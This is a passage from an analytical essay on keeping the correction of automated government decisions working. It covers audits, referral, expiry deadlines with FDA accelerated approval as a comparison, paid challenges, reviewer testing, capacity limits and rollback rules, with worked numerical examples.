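Much depends on what an agency does after its first reversal. Suppose, for example, that a program makes 1,000 decisions a day and a fault makes 2 per cent of them wrong. If the first correction takes 60 days, the program will have made 1,000 × 0.02 × 60 = 1,200 wrong decisions by then.

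Suppose 10 per cent of the people affected appeal, each appeal takes 60 days, and all of them succeed. If the agency corrects only the cases that people appeal, the fault keeps producing 20 errors a day. The agency could instead investigate what caused the first error, repair the rule within ten days and search its records for similar cases. The table is based on a search that finds 90 per cent of them, and it excludes any later appeals.

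| After one year | Agency corrects only appealed cases | First reversal triggers a search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions made | 7,300 | 1,400 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 610 | 1,260 |
| Wrong decisions still standing | 6,690 | 140 |

The search makes the challenge rate much less important. If only 1 per cent of people appealed instead of 10, an agency correcting errors case by case would correct a tenth as many. With a search, it would probably wait only about five more days for the first appeal.

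Searching takes staff time, because the agency must also check decisions that turn out to be right. Checking 3,500 of the 70,000 decisions made by then, at ten minutes each, would take about 583 hours. Searching after every reversal would be wasteful, since an error caused by a lost payslip is no reason to doubt the decisions on other people's claims. The reviewer must therefore record why the decision was wrong, and the agency should search when the cause is a rule, a data source or a model that it used in other cases.

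The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that Australian officials identify tribunal rulings that raise important legal or policy issues and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. The Australian Government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

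### Are shared faults easier to correct?

One advantage of a shared fault is that an institution can trace it and correct it for everyone, including people who never complained. Michigan's agency could list the fraud findings that involved MiDAS and check them all. To find the errors that caseworkers made while tired or distracted, an agency would have to examine every file again, and the new reviewers might make mistakes too.

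The comparison is less favourable to software when people follow a bad rule. Robodebt began in 2015 as a manual programme in which staff used averaged income, and the online system started a year later. The staff's errors had the same cause as the automated ones. Automation mainly let the department apply the rule to more people with less work.

Tracing the affected cases also requires good records and an institution willing to look for errors. Australian officials could have identified the averaged debts in 2017, but did not use that ability to correct everyone's case until the scheme had collapsed. Defenders of automated decisions can fairly say that a shared fault is easier to repair, but only when the institution looks for it.

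A learned model may have no single rule to search for. Suppose a lender finds that its model wrongly refuses people who have recently changed their names, because it treats their credit histories as short. Engineers could correct the model, run the new version on last year's stored applications, and have a person review every refusal that becomes an approval. They would not need to understand exactly how the old model went wrong. But they would need the original data, and retraining can change other decisions for unrelated reasons, so the reviewer would also see some refusals that had been correct.

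The search is also limited to the lender's own records. If five lenders use the same model, one fault can cause all of them to refuse the same applicant, and a successful appeal to one lender leaves the other four refusals in place. The model's supplier is then best placed to warn the other lenders, if the first lender reports the error to it.

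## What keeps a correction tier working?

An agency can search for similar cases only after someone has found the first error. Several measures make corrections less dependent on complaints, or show whether people are handling complaints well. The evidence is much better for random audits and deadlines than for the other measures.

### Random audits

An auditor who picks decisions at random can find errors that nobody contested, including errors in a person's favour. American states audit unemployment insurance this way, drawing random samples of payments and denials every week, according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Data on payments go back to 1988, and audits of denials began in 2001.

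Besides rereading the file, the investigators gather information from claimants, employers and third parties, reconstruct the decision, and record what caused any error and who was responsible. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from a workers' rights group, explains that states must take part, and that the federal government uses the audits of denials to "identify system-wide problems".

The audits find many errors that few claimants would report. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments at 12.65 per cent of the $36 billion that states paid in the 2025 reporting year, and underpayments at 0.5 per cent. The underpayment figure covers only people who received some benefits, and states estimate wrongful denials separately.

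The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the error rate and the precision required:

n = z²p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. To estimate a 5 per cent error rate to within one percentage point, an auditor needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01², or about 1,825 cases. This number hardly depends on the total number of decisions, provided the sample is a small part of the total. For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, an auditor could reach 1,825 cases in a year by checking five a day. Even if each audit took a full working day, about five investigators could do the work, compared with the dozen reviewers who handled appeals in the earlier example.

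Most states examine 480 payments a year, and 150 denials of each of three types. If 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the payments and 3.5 for each type of denial. A state that found 5 per cent of one type of denial wrong could not rule out a true rate of 2 per cent or 8 per cent.

The programme already covered Michigan when the state's software began making false accusations of fraud. The investigators may have examined too few of these cases, or nobody may have acted on what they found. An agency should therefore separately sample the decisions made under each new automated rule. A small sample is enough to detect a very high error rate. In Michigan, 85 per cent of the software's fraud findings were wrong, so an auditor who checked 20 of them would have found about 17 errors on average.

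Audits of denials also have two weaknesses that other institutions could easily copy by accident. In half of the 2024 audits of cases about how a job had ended, investigators did not interview the claimant, although the claimant's account may be crucial. By the time an investigator finds a wrong denial, a state's rules on finality sometimes prevent anyone from correcting it. An agency that audits AI decisions should give its auditors the power to reopen them.

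Unlike appeal statistics, the programme can also be used to estimate the correction probability. The Department of Labor defines two rates of improper denial. The first includes all errors investigators find. The second excludes errors the agency had already corrected or was correcting, and those where the claimant had won an appeal. If the first rate were 10 per cent and the second 7 per cent, the ordinary process would have dealt with about 30 per cent of the errors. This estimate may be slightly low, because some claimants win their appeals after the audit ends.

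### Automatic referral

An institution can also send some decisions to a reviewer without waiting for an appeal. This helps people who don't know they can appeal, or who are too ill or frightened to. But reviewing every decision would be expensive. In 2024, reviewing every Medicare Advantage denial would have meant almost nine times as many cases as patients and doctors appealed.

An institution therefore has to choose which decisions to refer. A review is worth its cost if

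psG > k

where p is the probability that the decision is wrong, s is the chance that the reviewer recognises the error, G is the harm that a correction prevents, and k is the cost of the review. In the earlier example of benefit suspensions, an error cost 5,000 if nobody corrected it and 400 if the agency corrected it after 30 days, so G is 4,600. If a review costs 50 and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of errors, the agency should refer any group of uncontested suspensions in which more than about 1.4 per cent are wrong. It should never spend 50 on reviewing a fee of 20. Random audits can supply p for each group, so an agency should set them up first.

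There is little direct evidence that automatic referral works. The best hint comes from Medicare Advantage, where failed appeals automatically go to outside review, and this may partly explain the high reversal rate. A referred file contains no argument from the person affected, so the reviewer is more likely to defer to the AI than in an appeal. The reviewer should contact that person before deciding.

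### Decisions that expire unless someone confirms them

An expiry date, like the one suggested earlier for benefit suspensions, ends wrong decisions without the affected person having to act, but it can also end correct ones. Suppose an agency suspends 1,000 benefit claims, 5 per cent of them wrongly, and its reviewers get through only 800 before the deadline. When the other 200 suspensions expire, about ten eligible people get their money back without appealing, but about 190 ineligible people are also paid again. The agency can reduce these mistaken payments by hiring enough reviewers.

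American drug regulation has a long record of early decisions with a deadline for confirmation. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to check for that benefit. People make these decisions and the trials take years, so the record is evidence about deadlines and incentives, not about AI.

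Companies have often missed the deadlines. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues studied 177 follow-up trials for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021 and found that 54 per cent missed their due date, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives a lower figure. Of 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original date, including four with trials between five and nearly twelve years overdue. The inspector general looked only at trials still unfinished in 2022, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues also counted trials that had finished late.

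Many trials that did finish failed to show that patients lived longer or better. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the cancer research association AACR, describes a study that followed 46 cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 of them (43 per cent) showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The FDA still converted 29 to regular approval, according to RAPS (2024), so at least nine conversions came without such evidence. Ten approvals were withdrawn and seven were still awaiting an outcome.

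One reason is that the FDA often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, it based 40 per cent on longer survival and 44 per cent on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. It based several others on tumour shrinkage, the kind of evidence that had usually supported the early approval. An official who checks an AI decision by rereading the database match it was based on makes the same mistake.

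Accelerated approval also isn't a true expiry rule, because a missed deadline doesn't end the approval. The company can keep selling the drug while it finishes the trial, unless the FDA acts to stop sales. Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue. Withdrawal was slow even when the evidence was poor. According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, the FDA took 207 days to review Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, and about two and a half years to withdraw it.

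A strict expiry date would also have had drawbacks. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022. If approvals had lapsed automatically whenever a trial ran late, some patients would have lost drugs that worked. Letting a benefit suspension lapse does less harm, because the claimant's payments resume.

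### What the 2022 reform changed

In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* now lets the agency require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug. By the date of approval, the agency must set conditions for any trial it requires. These can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

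The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval if a trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. The company still gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal to the commissioner or to someone who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. But the law allows the FDA to withdraw the approval without requiring it to, so a late trial still has no automatic consequence.

Some evidence supports the rule about starting early. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 early approvals of cancer drugs that the FDA later converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at the time of the early approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted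 accelerated approval*, found a similar gap in the time to withdrawal, which was 3.8 years with a trial under way and 7.3 years without. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed, so the early start may not explain the whole difference.

Delay can also be a sign of weak evidence. Drugs whose trials showed longer survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. If an agency's reviewers keep postponing one kind of case, the agency should check whether the evidence in those cases is weak.

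It is too early to tell how much the reform has reduced delays. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, and seven were more than a year late. These figures look better than the inspector general's, but the two counts use different units. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* reports 12 new accelerated approvals by early December but not how many trials were late.

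Failed trials do lead to withdrawals. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA withdrew one of Zepzelca's two approved uses on 30 September 2026 after a trial failed to show longer survival. But a study that never enrolls enough patients can't produce such a result. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a safety study that the FDA required when it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

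An agency that wants expiry to work for AI decisions should therefore start the review on the day the decision takes effect and require evidence from outside the original file. The decision should lapse automatically. If officials can extend the deadline, the agency should publish how often they do, because unlimited extensions would recreate the old drug approval system.

### Paying people to find errors

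Another approach is to reward outsiders for finding mistakes. Some systems built on blockchains (shared records that many computers keep in agreement) do this with an "optimistic" design. An operator processes a batch of transactions off the blockchain, then posts the result to it with a deposit. For a set period, often about a week, anyone can recompute the result and challenge it by posting their own deposit. The loser forfeits their deposit, and part of it goes to the winner. If nobody challenges the result, it becomes final.

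The reward gives strangers a reason to check results that don't affect them, and the deposit discourages baseless challenges. The difficulty is that checking pays only when there are errors to find. Suppose a check costs 1 and finding an error pays 50. If a share p of results is wrong, the average profit from a check is

50p − 1

Suppose checking a result costs 1 and finding an error earns a reward of 50. A checker who cares only about money will stop looking once fewer than 2 per cent of results are wrong. Competition makes the problem worse. If ten people check every result and each has an equal chance of collecting the reward, each can expect only 5 per error, and checking stops paying once errors fall below 20 per cent.

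Larger deposits don't solve this. Suppose a dishonest operator gains 100 from a false result that nobody catches and loses a deposit of 900 if someone does. Cheating pays if the chance of a check, q, satisfies

100(1 − q) > 900q

which means that q is below 10 per cent. If there is one checker, who never misses an error, the two sides settle where neither gains by changing course. The operator cheats 2 per cent of the time and the checker examines 10 per cent of the results. Raising the deposit to 9,900 would cut the checking to 1 per cent but leave the cheating at 2 per cent, because that figure depends only on the checker's cost and reward. To reduce it, the system must make checks cheaper or rewards larger.

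Challenges should be rare if the deposits work, since an operator who expects a challenge has little reason to post a false result. But they would be just as rare if everyone had stopped checking, so having few challenges is poor evidence that the results are right, just as the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that a denial was right.

One remedy is to plant known errors and pay checkers for finding those too. If the system plants errors in 3 per cent of results, a single checker earns at least 1.5 per check on average, a profit of at least 0.5, even when there are no real errors. The cost to the system is the rewards it pays for finding errors that were already known.

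Paid challenges work well for AI outputs that an outsider can easily test, such as computer code, but less well for benefit decisions. A computer can settle a blockchain dispute by repeating the calculation, but repeating a calculation can't establish whether a claimant lives with a partner. Strangers also shouldn't have access to the claimant's file, and a deposit would deter the people who most need to appeal. An agency could instead charge no deposit and pay advice charities for each successful challenge they bring with a claimant's consent.

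### Testing the reviewers

None of these measures helps much if the reviewer approves whatever the AI decided. An agency could routinely check for this by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. Researchers tested radiologists in a similar way by giving them wrong suggestions about mammograms. If a group of reviewers catches 60 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

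The result sets an upper limit on the correction probability. If 90 per cent of wrong suspensions reach a reviewer who recognises 60 per cent of them, the agency corrects 54 per cent, slightly below the break-even figure in the earlier example.

Planted errors take up review time and must never affect a real person. They also need to resemble the mistakes the AI makes. A reviewer who spots a birth date in the wrong century may still miss wages that belong to someone with a similar name. Auditors can make better test cases by changing the names and dates in errors they have already found.

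Blind second decisions avoid the need to invent errors. Two officials judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers, and the overlap between the errors they find gives an estimate of how many both of them missed. If the first finds A errors, the second finds B, and they have M in common, the estimated total is

A × B ÷ M

Suppose the two officials check the same 1,000 decisions. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so they probably both missed about four. The first official caught about 75 per cent of the errors and the second about 60 per cent.

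The formula assumes that when one official catches an error, the other is no more likely to catch it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate. The formula also assumes that both officials are right whenever they report an error, so someone has to settle their disagreements. This method at least doubles the review time, so it suits a sample better than every case.

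### Limiting decisions to what reviewers can handle

Software can increase the number of decisions overnight, but an agency needs months to hire and train reviewers. A capacity limit ties the two together:

N ≤ H ÷ (at)

Reviewers can keep up only if N ≤ H/(a × t), where N is the number of AI decisions a day, H is the reviewers' available hours a day, a is the share of decisions that need review, and t is the hours per review. With 100 hours a day and half an hour per review, the limit is 10,000 decisions a day if 2 per cent are challenged and need review.

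If a fault triples the challenge rate to 6 per cent, 600 cases arrive each day and the reviewers finish 200. After 30 days the backlog is 12,000 cases, which would take 60 days to clear even if no more arrived. The formula would have cut the limit to about 3,300 decisions a day as soon as the challenge rate rose. Michigan had no such mechanism to limit its fraud software's decisions when appeals accumulated.

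A limit based only on the challenge rate would reward an agency for making appeals difficult. The agency should therefore base the limit on the audited error rate or the challenge rate, whichever is higher. If audits show that 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, 10,000 decisions a day contain 500 errors, and reviewers who can handle 200 cases a day could not correct them all even if every victim appealed. The limit would then be 4,000 decisions a day, or lower if people also contest correct decisions. Some cases would be delayed because they would have to wait or go to staff.

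### When to return to pre-approval

An agency can follow the condition of its correction tier with a few figures.

| Measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Error rate, including uncontested decisions | Random audits |
| Correction probability | Share of audited errors that the ordinary process had already corrected |
| Reviewers' detection rate | Planted errors and blind second decisions |
| Latency | Time from each wrong decision to its correction |
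| Backlog | Waiting cases divided by the number reviewers finish in a day |

The agency should decide in advance which results will end the arrangement, as developers do with rollback triggers. One reasonable rule is to return to pre-approval when the expected loss from acting first, calculated from the pessimistic end of each estimate, exceeds the loss from waiting.

In the suspension example, the loss from waiting is 120 per case. Suppose an audit of 1,825 suspensions finds 91 errors, 80 per cent of which the agency had already corrected. The error rate is about 5 per cent but could plausibly be 6. Because the audit found only 91 errors, the true correction probability could be as low as 72 per cent. The pessimistic loss from acting first is then 0.06 × (0.72 × 400 + 0.28 × 5,000), or about 101 per case. This is less than 120, so the agency can continue to act first.

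If the next audit finds that the agency corrected only 70 per cent, the pessimistic figure is 61 per cent, and the loss based on that figure rises to about 132. The agency should then go back to pre-approval, even though its best estimate of the loss is still only 89. This rule will sometimes stop a system that was working well enough. That seems acceptable when people may lose their homes because of an uncorrected error, but an agency whose mistakes do little harm could use its best estimates instead.

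The agency should apply the rule as soon as a backlog appears rather than wait for the next audit, because the correction probability may already be falling. It must also plan for the extra work, since reviewers with 100 hours a day can check only 1,200 suspensions in advance at five minutes each. They should start with the cases where delay would do the most harm, and the other claimants should keep their benefits until someone has reviewed their files.
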